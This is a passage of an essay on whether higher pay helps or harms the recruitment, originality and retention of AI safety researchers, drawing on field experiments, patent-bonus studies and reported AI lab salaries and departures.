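The investigators also failed more often. They published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work. This fits the idea that they took more risks, and is harder to explain if the institute merely picked the best scientists.

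The two groups had similar output for three years after the appointments. The investigators began to produce more only after four or five years, so a safety organisation that copied the scheme and assessed it after two years would probably conclude that it had failed.

Bigger budgets could easily explain why the investigators published more papers. Azoulay and colleagues call the investigators' research budgets relatively lavish, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. But if the money had only let them do more of the same work, the number of their papers in the top 1% should also have risen by about 39%, not 97%. Freedom and patience probably explain part of the difference, although a large budget can also pay for an ambitious experiment that a small laboratory could not attempt.

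Azoulay and colleagues do not list personal income among the differences between the two schemes, so their study is evidence about secure and flexible research funding rather than high salaries. A charity with $600,000 to spend on one researcher could offer $200,000 a year for three years or $120,000 a year for five. The Howard Hughes results support the longer contract, if the researcher would accept the lower salary.

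The main weakness is still selection, because the institute's judges may have recognised scientists who were about to do something new anyway. Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, found that future prizewinners were more innovative than other scientists and that the gap grew each year until the prize, so honours often go to people who are already pulling ahead. Azoulay and colleagues' adjustments reduce this problem but can't remove it. The best students may also have chosen the investigators' laboratories, since the 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90.

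Prestige seems less important. If scientists had been citing the investigators more because of their new status, citations to papers written before the appointment should have risen too. Azoulay and two colleagues found that an appointment had only a very modest effect on those citations.

### Bonuses for patents and ideas

Paying company employees for their inventions is closer to what people usually mean by paying for results. *Inventor Rewards, Specialization, and Innovation Performance* (2025) examined a Chinese policy that made state-owned companies pay employees for patented inventions, using data on 1,742 inventors at 216 listed companies. As Nanyang Technological University's *Paying Inventors More Doesn't Always Lead to Better Ideas* (2026) explains, the payments generally led to more patents, but much of the increase came from less inventive ones. Inventors seem to have turned to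 ideas they could patent quickly.

If a company pays $5,000 per patent, an inventor who can finish either six easy inventions a year or one hard one will earn $30,000 from the easy inventions or $5,000 from the hard one. The inventor may enjoy hard problems as much as ever and still sensibly choose the easy ones. A drop in inventiveness under such a scheme therefore does not show that money reduced anyone's interest in the work.

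Specialists, who knew one technical field deeply, responded by producing fewer but more inventive patents, unlike generalists, who worked across several fields. The researchers think specialists care about their reputation among a small group of experts, who would notice a series of trivial patents. Generalists who worked with specialists also produced fewer but more inventive patents, perhaps because they adopted their colleagues' standards.

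Safety researchers also belong to a small community, and many care what a few respected colleagues think. Concern for their reputation might protect them from the worst effects of a bonus for each paper, but it protects originality only if the community values originality.

Companies may also reward poor inventions and miss good ones, as Giarratana, Mariani and Weller (2018) point out in *Rewards for Patents and Inventor Behaviors in Industrial Research and Development*. A patent can help an inventor's career even without a bonus. Chien, Farre-Mensa and Grennan compared inventors whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict examiners, and found evidence that receiving a patent led to promotions, work with star collaborators and breakthrough inventions. Some of the benefit that a company credits to its bonuses could therefore come from recognition.

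Rewards worked better at HCL Technologies, an Indian outsourcing company that wanted its staff to suggest improvements for clients. In *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas*, Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth (2017) studied 19 client teams with more than 11,000 employees. The company randomly assigned some teams to a 13-month reward scheme. If a client accepted an idea, the employee who suggested it earned points worth about 2.2% of a junior employee's monthly pay after tax. If the client gave the idea the top rating once it was in use, the employee earned about another 40%. Employees could exchange the points for goods such as smartphones.

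The rewards raised the share of ideas that managers passed to clients by about 20 percentage points, and the share the company accepted for use by 15 to 18 points. More employees took part, but each submitted fewer ideas, so the total number hardly changed. Employees seem to have put more work into their best ideas. The estimated profit per idea rose by about 36%, but this could be due to chance.

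The company then stopped the rewards, much as Deci had stopped paying students for puzzles. The quality of ideas returned to its earlier level but did not fall below it, and the wider participation continued. People who had submitted ideas before the rewards began, presumably the most interested, responded no worse than the others. This is evidence against lasting crowding out in an ordinary job, though past participation is only a rough measure of interest.

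HCL's managers compared simple averages for the two groups, decided that the rewards didn't work and dropped them. Gibbs and colleagues found a benefit after accounting for earlier differences between the teams and for ideas still under review. When the company saw their analysis, it introduced a similar scheme for everyone. With only 19 teams, one or two unusual ones could still have affected the results, but the analysis at least compared each team with its own past.

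HCL probably got better ideas because a client had to want an idea before its author earned anything. In China, inventors could earn money for an invention that was new enough to patent but not very useful. A safety organisation has no clients to judge usefulness, so the nearest equivalent might be to reward researchers when other research groups adopt their methods. That would favour work that people can use now. HCL's scheme had the same bias because it rewarded practical improvements, and nobody measured how original they were.

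In 2007, the economists Lerner and Wulf reported that companies whose research chiefs had more long-term incentives tended to produce patents that were cited more often. They found no such link for short-term bonuses. This fits Manso's model, but the causation could run the other way. Companies with promising research may be more willing to offer long-term rewards, or confident research chiefs may ask for them.

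### A basic income for artists

Ireland ran the closest thing to a trial of secure pay for creative people. Between 2022 and 2025, the government gave 2,000 artists and arts workers €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year, whatever they produced. It chose the recipients by lottery from 8,200 applicants, according to King's College London's *Ireland's basic income scheme for artists points at how governments could help sectors in crisis*. The government also surveyed about 1,000 people who did not receive the money, for comparison.

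After two years, recipients in Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts pilot were spending 11 more hours a week on their creative work than the comparison group, according to The Journal of Music's *Ireland publishes latest report on Basic Income for the Arts Pilot*. They also rated their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, compared with 6. They produced more works, invested more in their practice and spent less time working in other sectors, the Government of Ireland reported in *Basic Income for the Arts: less anxiety, more productivity, greater life satisfaction*.

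The size of the effect on working time is uncertain. King's College London cites a later cost-benefit report that put the increase at up to four hours a week. Each extra hour of creative work cost about €30 in payments if recipients gained 11 hours a week, and about €81 if they gained four. The artists also reported their own hours, and those who won the ballot may have wanted the scheme to look successful.

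Still, this is useful evidence against the broad claim that money makes creative people stop caring about their work. The recipients could have taken the payment and done less, but they did more. *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over 100 million in social and economic benefits*, from the Government of Ireland, reports that their income from the arts also rose by more than €500 a month.

The main reason is probably that the money let the artists give up other work. BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025) quotes a campaign group's figures for October 2023, when more than half the comparison group struggled to afford basics such as food, clothes and heating, compared with 17% of the general population. For someone in that position, €325 a week can replace a job in a café. A raise wouldn't free up hours in the same way for a researcher who already works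 full-time on AI safety for $150,000. The Irish results are more relevant to someone who does safety research in the evenings or lives on small grants between fellowships.

The additional works were not necessarily better or more original, and none of these results include blind ratings of the art. The financial case for the scheme doesn't depend on originality. The cost-benefit report estimated a net cost of just under €72 million and a return to society of €1.39 for each euro. Improved wellbeing accounted for almost €80 million of the benefit, or about four fifths, and the public's enjoyment of the arts for €16.9 million.

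The results helped win political support, and all the parties in Ireland's 2024 election promised to extend the scheme. The government has since made it permanent, again with 2,000 places, as Smithsonian Magazine reports in *Ireland Makes a Program Offering Basic Income for Artists Permanent*. The government has also promised to try to increase the number to 2,200. Most of the 2022 applicants would still miss out, which has caused some resentment.

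### Inventors who lost money

People with good jobs can have money worries too. The economists Shai Bernstein, Timothy McQuade and Richard Townsend compared inventors who worked for the same company and lived in the same metropolitan area, but whose homes lost different amounts of value when house prices collapsed in 2008. Those who lost more became less productive, and their inventions were less valuable. The effect was stronger among people who had little equity in their homes before the crash and were therefore closer to serious financial trouble.

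This is some of the best evidence that an inventor's private finances affect the quality of their work, because it compares inventors with largely the same employer, job and research budget. People choose where to live, so the inventors in the worst-hit neighbourhoods might have differed in other ways. But the result makes sense in Manso's model, because someone who could lose their home if they lost their job has a strong reason to choose the method that will probably work this year.

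A raise that lets a researcher pay off debts or build up a year's savings could make it easier to take risks, while a further $200,000 a year might make little difference to someone who already feels secure. A loss may also affect people more than a gain of the same size. The inventors' losses therefore support paying safety researchers enough to be financially secure, but they can't show whether paying as much as a lab does would produce more original work than paying a comfortable salary.

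Savings may matter more than current income here. A researcher who has saved two years' expenses can risk a project that might fail, but can also quit, as some inventors do after their company lists on the stock market. An organisation that can't match a lab's salary could provide some of the same security by offering a longer contract, or by promising several months' pay to anyone whose project ends.

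## Does high pay attract better researchers or less committed ones?

A safety organisation that offers more money will attract different applicants. Some will be better researchers, and some may care less about AI risk. Economists have tested this trade-off in field experiments, though with health workers and local civil servants rather than researchers.

### Who accepts at which salary

Besley and Ghatak's model can show how much less money a committed worker will accept. Suppose the employer pays the lowest fixed wage it can, $w$, and has to match an outside offer worth $u$. The worker's payoff works out at $w + (b+\theta)^2/2$, so the smallest bonus that will attract them is

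$$b = \sqrt{2(u-w)} - \theta$$

The square root is the bonus that someone indifferent to the mission would need, and $\theta$ is how much less a person needs because they care about it. Better offers elsewhere raise the bonus for everyone. Effort is $b+\theta$, so two people with the same outside offer work equally hard, and the employer gains from hiring the committed one by paying them less.

Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able and that employers can see who cares about what. A safety organisation can't assume either. A simpler model leaves out effort and lets ability vary. A candidate accepts if

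$$w + \theta \ge u$$

where $w$ is the salary, $\theta$ is now the value in dollars a year that they put on working for the mission, and $u$ is their best outside offer. Suppose that strong researchers have offers of $600,000 and weaker ones have offers of $200,000. Committed people value the mission at $250,000 a year and others at $50,000.

| Candidate | Lowest salary they accept | At $200,000 | At $400,000 | At $600,000 |
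|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, committed | $350,000 | declines | accepts | accepts |
| Strong, uncommitted | $550,000 | declines | declines | accepts |
| Weaker, committed | nothing | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Weaker, uncommitted | $150,000 | accepts | accepts | accepts |

At $200,000, the organisation gets no strong researchers, and its staff aren't particularly committed either, because weaker researchers accept whether or not they care much about the mission. At $400,000, it can hire someone who is both strong and committed. Strong researchers who don't care much about the mission still turn down that salary, so anyone who passes a good test of ability must be committed.

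At $600,000, that is no longer guaranteed. If there are nine uncommitted strong researchers for every committed one, an organisation that tests only ability will hire a committed person one time in ten. In this example, raising pay first improves both the ability and the commitment of the staff, then makes commitment much rarer.

The benefit of high pay depends on the organisation being able to test ability. If it can't tell strong candidates from weaker ones, it may pay $400,000 to somebody who would have come for $150,000. Programming skill is fairly easy to test, but the ability to have original ideas about AI safety is not, and past publications are little help in judging a newcomer.

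The example also assumes that the outside job does nothing for the mission, but many strong safety researchers could join a lab's safety team instead. If a committed researcher values that team's work at $200,000 a year, the charity must pay them at least $550,000, which is also the uncommitted researcher's minimum. No salary would then attract only the committed researcher.

An organisation can also attract people by changing the work. Besley and Ghatak show that an employer may do best to choose a mission halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, because a worker who likes the mission more needs less pay. If the strong, committed researcher valued the job at $300,000 instead of $250,000 because they could choose their own projects, the charity could hire them for $300,000 instead of $350,000.

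But Besley and Ghatak warn that hiring people who agree with the mission can make an organisation conservative and resistant to innovation. A team whose members all joined because they believe in one approach to AI safety may be slow to abandon it when a better one appears.

### Higher wages in Mexico

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) tested the effect of salary directly. In 2011, the Mexican government was hiring 350 people to find out what communities needed in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities and report it to the federal government. It advertised the jobs in 106 towns. In 65 towns, chosen at random by the researchers, applicants heard that the job paid 5,000 pesos a month (about $500). In the other 41, they heard that it paid 3,750.

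The higher wage attracted more able applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. They were also more conscientious. The number of applicants per town rose by 26%, although that increase could be due to chance.

Applicants in the high-wage towns scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about wanting to serve the public. But they answered it as part of a recruitment exam, and anyone who wants a government job can guess that they should agree with statements about civic duty. About 60% of applicants in the low-wage towns said they had done charity work in the past year, and the share was roughly 10 percentage points lower in the high-wage towns. The two groups didn't differ in volunteering.

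Dal Bó and colleagues explain how higher pay could attract people who are both more able and more motivated. Suppose each person's outside offer is twice the pay they would give up for the mission, so more committed people have better offers. Someone who would give up $100,000 for the mission has an offer of $200,000 and needs a salary of $100,000. Someone who would give up $300,000 has an offer of $600,000 and needs $300,000. A low salary then keeps out the most committed people because they have the best outside offers. If commitment and ability are unrelated, their model predicts that higher pay will make the average applicant less motivated, as critics of high salaries expect.

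Nobody knows how ability and commitment are related in AI safety. More able people could easily be more committed if understanding the technical arguments makes people more worried, but labs also employ many very able people who have heard the arguments and chosen other work.

The higher wage also made it easier to fill the jobs. Of the people selected for an offer, 43% took the job at the lower wage and 58% at the higher one. Few people in either group explicitly refused. Most of the difference came from candidates the government couldn't reach when it called back three or four weeks after the exam. Some of them had presumably found other work. Among the people it did reach whose job was more than 200 kilometres from home, about 25% accepted at the lower wage and about 80% at the higher one. Salary might similarly matter most when a safety organisation needs people to move to an expensive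 city or another country.

The study followed applicants only until they accepted or declined, so it can't show whether the better-paid recruits did better work.

### Career prospects in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that did measure performance, but varied the advertised career prospects instead of wages. In 2010, the researchers worked with the government as it recruited two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Posters in 24 randomly chosen districts advertised the job as a way into a career as a nurse or clinical officer, while posters in the other 24 presented it as a chance to serve the community. None of the posters mentioned pay.

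Once hired, everyone learned of the same career opportunities and trained together for a year. Any later difference between the groups should therefore come from differences in who applied, not in what they stood to gain. An ideal study of salaries in AI safety would make the same kind of comparison.

The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. These applicants also seemed somewhat less devoted to their communities, but the difference wasn't statistically clear, and the measure was biased against ambitious people. Half of it depended on whether applicants expected to be living in the community in five to ten years. Someone who hopes to become a doctor might expect to move away but care just as much about patients.

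Even this difference did not appear among the applicants with the best exam results. Ashraf and colleagues propose that very able people have better options elsewhere, so those who still apply probably care about the work. The $400,000 salary in the example relies on the same theory. The selection panels gave exam results a lot of weight, so they mostly hired from the applicants among whom ability and commitment did not conflict.

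The health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits than the other recruits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served than in the other areas. These workers were no more likely to leave than the others.

These impressive results count against the idea that appealing to self-interest must produce worse workers in a job with a mission. But people in rural Zambia rarely had to choose between a health job and a very well-paid one. More than half of those qualified to apply had been out of work or in unpaid work over the past year. Ambition might also be useful in a job where more visits are nearly always better. Research has no good equivalent to the number of visits, and an ambitious researcher may choose projects that help their career.

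### Expected earnings in Uganda

Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women to give health advice and check on mothers and babies in their own villages. BRAC paid them no salary, but they earned money by selling soap, salt, medicine and other goods at a profit. Their earnings varied enormously.

Health workers' earnings varied, so Deserranno could change what candidates expected without changing the job. In 315 villages, randomly assigned leaflets truthfully said that health workers earned "up to" 200,000 shillings a month, an average of 30,000, or "at least" 7,000.

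According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, the leaflet advertising the highest earnings for BRAC health workers attracted about three applicants per job, compared with two for the leaflet advertising the lowest. But women who had already volunteered in health care, the people BRAC most wanted, were 36% less likely to apply, while those who had not were three times as likely to. When the new health workers could give money privately to a public health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less than those recruited with the lowest.

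They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years. Disappointment probably explains some of this, since they had heard about earnings of 200,000 shillings and most would have made far less. Deserranno thinks differences in commitment explain much of the gap, but accounting for them reduced the gap by only 40%. But the more committed workers performed better, and still did on most measures when Deserranno left out people who had quit.

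To find out why the high figure put volunteers off, Deserranno showed the same leaflets to 6,844 women in other villages. About 40% of those who saw the lowest figure thought that people did the job mainly to earn money, compared with about 47% of those who saw the highest. Those who saw the highest figure also expected health workers to spend more of their time selling, but didn't expect the job to be harder or the hours longer. This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's explanation of crowding out, except that the women took the money as a sign that the work did less good, not that it was dull.

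### Why the experiments disagree

Deserranno's explanation is that the Ugandan women knew little about the job or the employer, whereas the Mexican and Zambian jobs were salaried government posts with a well-known recruiter and one kind of task. This is plausible, especially given how BRAC's workers earned money. A health worker had to sell a lot of goods to make 200,000 shillings, so it was reasonable to see high earnings as a sign of a sales job. A large fixed salary doesn't imply anything similar about how a researcher will spend the day.

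The employers also differed in how much choice they had. In Zambia, each job drew more than seven applications, and panels could pick people with high exam scores. BRAC had two or three applicants for each post. It looked for women who cared about the community, but it couldn't hire volunteers who hadn't applied. Higher expected earnings also brought no compensating gain in education, perhaps because women in these villages differed little in schooling. An employer benefits from a larger pool only if it contains better people and the employer can recognise them.

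A third difference is how the researchers measured commitment. The reassuring result in Mexico came from a questionnaire, while the worrying one in Uganda came from real donations and how long people stayed. The two results might look less contradictory if the Mexican study had also followed its recruits for two years.

In AI safety, the Ugandan result is most relevant to little-known organisations. If a new company that sells safety tests to labs pays extremely well, committed researchers might suspect that it cares mainly about sales. A well-known charity with a published research record runs less risk of this, because applicants can judge its mission from its work. In response to the findings, BRAC stressed that the role was voluntary and played down the earnings. A safety organisation could instead describe its mission clearly and still state the salary.

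None of the three experiments measured originality, and the salaries were a tiny fraction of what a lab pays. The Mexican wages differed by a third, while a safety researcher may choose between salaries that differ by a factor of three. The experiments support modest raises by a known employer that selects carefully, but they don't show at what point further raises would start to attract mostly uncommitted people.

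### Scientists who accept less to do science

The best-known evidence that researchers will give up money for work they value comes from the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which compared job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral positions. Some employers let researchers pursue their own research agenda and publish the results, and others did not. When the same person had offers from both kinds of employer, those that allowed this freedom tended to offer less money.

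To measure how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, it is essential to compare offers made to the same person. Suppose a star could earn $150,000 in a job that allows publication or $180,000 in one that doesn't, while an average scientist could earn $100,000 or $120,000. If the star takes the first job and the average scientist takes the second, the job that allows publication will appear to pay $30,000 more in a salary survey, even though each scientist would have to give up a sixth of their pay to be able to publish. In Stern's data, too, the lower pay in jobs that allow publication appeared only after accounting for differences between scientists.

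A later survey by Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach, *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), asked more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering how they would trade salary against permission to publish. Their answers varied widely. An employer that sets salaries by the average pay cut students would accept in order to publish will therefore lose some good people who care little about publishing and a lot about money.

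These studies are closer to AI safety than the experiments with health workers, because they involve researchers with several good options. But they measure a taste for science rather than a wish to prevent a catastrophe. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to join a safety charity may do it because the charity offers interesting problems and lets them publish. That person could be very creative and still choose the most interesting question over the one that would reduce risk most.

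### Would employers choose commitment?

If higher pay attracts both more and less committed researchers, the organisation has to choose between them, and hiring managers may not give commitment much weight. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, set up a small job market in a Canadian university laboratory. Twenty participants acted as workers. They solved addition problems, which measured ability, and one worker in each pair decided how many of ten tokens to share with the other, which measured generosity. Another 96 people acted as managers, who saw both results and said how much each worker was worth to them, with real money at stake.

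In one of the jobs, workers could earn money by shirking at the manager's expense, so managers had a good reason to want considerate workers. They still valued one more correct answer about three times as much as one more token given away. Managers from science, technology, engineering and mathematics valued it about eight times as much. Technical people presumably do much of the hiring for AI safety research, which is a reason to expect an organisation with a richer mix of applicants to choose ability over commitment when it can't get both.

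Favouring ability would not necessarily be a mistake. Leal measured what managers wanted, and the task was adding numbers, where skill obviously matters. In Zambia, panels that favoured ability got excellent health workers. The danger is greater in research, where people often choose their own problems and a manager may not notice for years that someone has chosen badly.

Managers also favoured people like themselves. The most generous third of managers valued workers' generosity 76% more than the others did. A safety organisation founded by committed people may therefore keep hiring committed people for a while without formally testing for commitment. But if a few people who are less committed become managers, they may care less about commitment when they hire, and the organisation could drift from its mission even if no individual changed their mind.

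### The argument over low pay

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and support the most effective ways of doing good, have argued about this question for years. The movement has provided much of the money and many of the staff for AI safety charities. Some members worry that salaries well above what charities usually pay will attract people whose main aim isn't to do good. In a small organisation, each of those people can influence which questions it studies and whom it hires next.

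One proposed remedy is to use moderate pay as a test of commitment. Applicants can learn to talk convincingly about AI risk in an interview, but giving up a large salary is hard to fake. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an action that is worth taking only for someone who has the quality it signals. The argument gets stronger as more people learn what safety organisations want to hear.

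However, accepting a low salary is not always a sacrifice. In the example above, the weaker candidates give up nothing by taking a job at $200,000 because they have no better offer, so their acceptance is not evidence of commitment. The strong, committed researcher who takes $400,000 gives up $200,000 a year, which is real evidence of commitment despite the high salary. An employer that wants to use pay to judge commitment should look at how much a candidate gives up.

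Even the size of the sacrifice can be a misleading sign of commitment, because people differ in what they can afford. Suppose a charity pays $90,000. One candidate owns a house and has $500,000 in savings, while another, equally committed, has two children and needs $130,000 for rent and childcare. Only the first can accept, and the charity may wrongly conclude that the second cared less. *Considerations on Compensation*, an essay by a software engineer who donates to an AI safety charity, mentions the cost of owning a home or raising children near San Francisco, where many of these jobs are. It adds that people who take a pay cut have less money to fall back on if their plans change, and that engineers who leave industry may find it harder to return. These engineers could lose more in future earnings than they do from the pay cut itself.

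Low pay also selects for commitment to the wrong thing. Many people would accept a modest salary to work for an animal shelter, a church or a museum, and that willingness doesn't show that they will think carefully about which AI research matters most. Research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to give to others, including distant strangers, and wanting to help in the most effective way. Critics have replied that this is fairly large by the standards of personality research, and that the questionnaires were designed to predict interest in effective altruism, which makes them a poor guide to how the two traits are related. Still, it seems unwise to infer from people's willingness to give that they want to help effectively, when an employer could ask candidates to choose between research projects and explain their reasons.

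*Considerations on Compensation* argues that organisations with enough money should generally pay market rates. Many engineers have never heard of these organisations, and a surprisingly high salary could get their attention. The essay acknowledges that some applicants would be uncommitted or would pretend to care, but argues that the hiring process should screen them out. The evidence from Zambia suggests that screening can work when employers have many applicants and a good test, but it is less promising for commitment, which an exam can't measure.

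High salaries might also discourage some very committed people. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may reason that a well-paid job will attract another good candidate anyway, so they should work where they are needed more. In the salary example, $\theta$ would then fall as $w$ rises. There is no good evidence on how common this reasoning is.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "pay" to mean both financial support and financial incentives. Support lets someone do work they already want to do, for instance by covering rent, childcare or debt repayments. An incentive gives someone who would otherwise prefer another job a reason to take this one. Raising a fellowship stipend from $30,000 to $60,000 may be mostly support, while raising a salary from $400,000 to $600,000 is almost entirely an incentive.

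Support with expenses such as childcare is easier to aim at the right people than higher pay. If a charity pays up to $40,000 a year towards childcare, the offer is valuable to parents but doesn't attract someone who just wants more money. A $40,000 raise for everyone appeals to both. But childcare support won't win over a researcher with a $600,000 offer, who can already afford childcare. Even the committed researcher in the example wants $350,000, far more than anyone needs to live on.

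A charity that wants committed researchers has to offer a financial incentive and learn from experience how large it should be. The offers that candidates reject are probably its best guide. The salary is likely too low if people who have worked on AI safety unpaid keep turning the charity down for better-paid jobs. It may be too high to help select for commitment if the charity starts filling its posts with able people who had shown no interest in AI safety before they saw the advertisement.

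## Do lab-level salaries keep safety researchers or draw them away?

A charity that raises its salaries may still lose researchers if a lab offers several times as much. Labs also compete with each other for staff and lose people despite paying a lot. Nearly all figures on lab pay and departures cover staff in general, of whom safety researchers are a small part.

### Salaries and shares

American employers that hire foreign staff on H-1B visas must report the salaries to the government. In the first quarter of 2025, according to American Bazaar, OpenAI reported paying 29 technical employees an average of $292,115, and Anthropic reported paying 14 an average of $387,500. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, paid three people $450,000 each and a fourth $500,000. The samples are small, and the figures leave out bonuses and shares.

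Advertised salaries are similar. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers, a senior grade, base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

Salary can be a small part of what a lab pays, so a charity that paid $300,000 might be less competitive than it seems. *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It* (Lessin) describes the usual start-up package as a cash salary plus equity that vests, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep it. *What OpenAI Researcher Salaries Tell Us About The AI Talent Battle* (Konrad, 2025) reports that in mid-2025 top researchers could get more than $10 million a year for changing employers. A salary of $405,000 would be about 4% of $10 million.

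### Meta's offers and the replies

Meta went furthest on pay when it recruited for a new "superintelligence" team in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Altman was trying to keep those staff, so his account isn't neutral. Konrad adds that Wired reported a few offers far above $100 million and that Meta disputed this report.

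Matt Deitke's reported $250 million package is the extreme case. According to The New York Times, he had already turned down about half as much. $250 million would pay about 310 researchers $200,000 a year for four years.

OpenAI responded to the poaching partly with money. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the poaching felt like a burglary and that the company was reconsidering its pay. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards worth up to several million dollars each, paid over two years.

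In a podcast interview that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not change how it sets salaries to match Meta's offers. Anthropic assigns each employee a level and pays everyone at that level in the same way. Amodei said it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Meta had happened to pick that person. He also said that Meta was trying to buy commitment to a mission, and that money can't buy this.

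Anthropic's rule can be defended on practical as well as moral grounds. If a lab has 100 equally skilled researchers earning $1 million each, matching a single $10 million offer costs an extra $9 million a year. If the other 99 then demand and get the same pay, the extra cost rises to $900 million a year. A charity with ten researchers faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

Staff who turned Meta down were not necessarily making a financial sacrifice, though. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. Even allowing for new shares issued, many employees who kept theirs made very large gains. They couldn't have known this in 2025, but they could hope for it, so their refusals are weak evidence that they put the mission ahead of money.

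Huge offers did not reliably keep people at Meta either. Wired reported in August 2025 that at least three researchers had quit the new team within about two months, and two of them had gone back to OpenAI. Wired didn't report how much they had been offered.

### Who moves and who stays

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. In 2025 it reported that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI.

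Anthropic's staff might have stayed for the mission, their colleagues or the rising value of their shares, and the retention figures can't separate these reasons. The figures also mostly cover the period before Meta's largest offers. Measuring how pay affects retention would require comparing similar people at the same lab who stood to gain different amounts by staying, and no such comparison has turned up.

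The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind now join Anthropic. This is a share of leavers, so it is weak evidence about how well DeepMind keeps people. The share would be the same if 4 out of 100 researchers left in a year and one joined Anthropic, or if 40 left and ten joined.

In June 2026, Google lost two of its most famous researchers within a week. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 summarised a Business Insider article that attributed such moves mainly to shares (*谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？*, 2026). Google was already worth more than $4 trillion, so its shares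 would rise tenfold only if it became a $40 trillion company. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet gone public, and their shares had much more room to grow. The article acknowledged that researchers may also like working at a company focused on advanced AI.

Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year despite high salaries, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, said in July 2026 that exhaustion had forced the decision to leave, and two days later Weng was reported to be joining OpenAI. Founders usually own large stakes in their company, so their view of its future probably matters more to them than their salary.

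Some people have also clearly left labs because of safety. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026, only two months before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

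Lab pay doesn't keep every safety researcher. A resignation over safety may make international news, while people who stay for the money seldom say so. Public resignations therefore make lab pay look less effective at retaining researchers than it is.

### How shares hold people

A typical grant of shares vests over four years. The employee gets nothing in the first year, then a quarter of the shares at once, and the rest in monthly or quarterly portions. Anyone who leaves early keeps the vested shares and loses the others.

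Unvested shares give people the strongest reason to stay when the share price has risen. If a researcher joins a lab with a $2 million stock grant that vests over four years, and the price then rises fivefold, the shares vest at a rate of $2.5 million a year. After two years the researcher has $5 million and would lose another $5 million by leaving. A rival that thinks the researcher is worth $1 million a year would have to offer much more than that, which helps explain why companies pay signing bonuses.

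After four years the researcher owns the full $10 million and keeps it even if they leave. The lab can offer another grant, but it will probably base the size on the current share price. If the new grant is worth $600,000 a year, the researcher's yearly income from shares drops by about three quarters, even though the company is doing well. Departures are therefore likely to rise when early grants finish vesting.

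When a company goes public, its staff and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell most of their shares. This delays when staff have cash to live on, but it gives them little financial reason to stay, because anyone who resigns keeps their vested shares and waits the same time to sell them.

### When the shares pay out

A large payout can make further pay much less important. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them, however much they already have. On this assumption, the benefit of earning an extra $p$ is

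$$\ln\left(1+\frac{p}{W}\right)$$

where $W$ is the person's existing wealth. For someone with $500,000, an extra $1 million is worth 1.10 on this scale. For someone with $20 million, it is worth 0.05, less than a twentieth as much.

By the same formula, a researcher who would gain 0.2 on this scale from a year at a safety charity would give up about $110,000 for that year if they had $500,000, and about $4.4 million if they had $20 million. This amount is $\theta$ in the earlier hiring model, and it can increase greatly when a researcher becomes rich, even if they care no more about the mission than before. A charity that could not afford a committed lab researcher in 2025 might be able to hire the same person for a modest salary after a payout.

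Google's self-driving car project is the best-known case of payouts that seem to have led staff to leave. For several years, Google had set aside bonuses and shares for the team, in amounts that depended on the project's value. At the end of 2015 it multiplied these amounts, in one case by 16, Bloomberg reported in 2017. Several leading members left over the following year, and people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the payouts were one reason, because staff no longer needed a secure job. Staff may also have left because the project had a new chief executive and had been slow to produce something it could sell.

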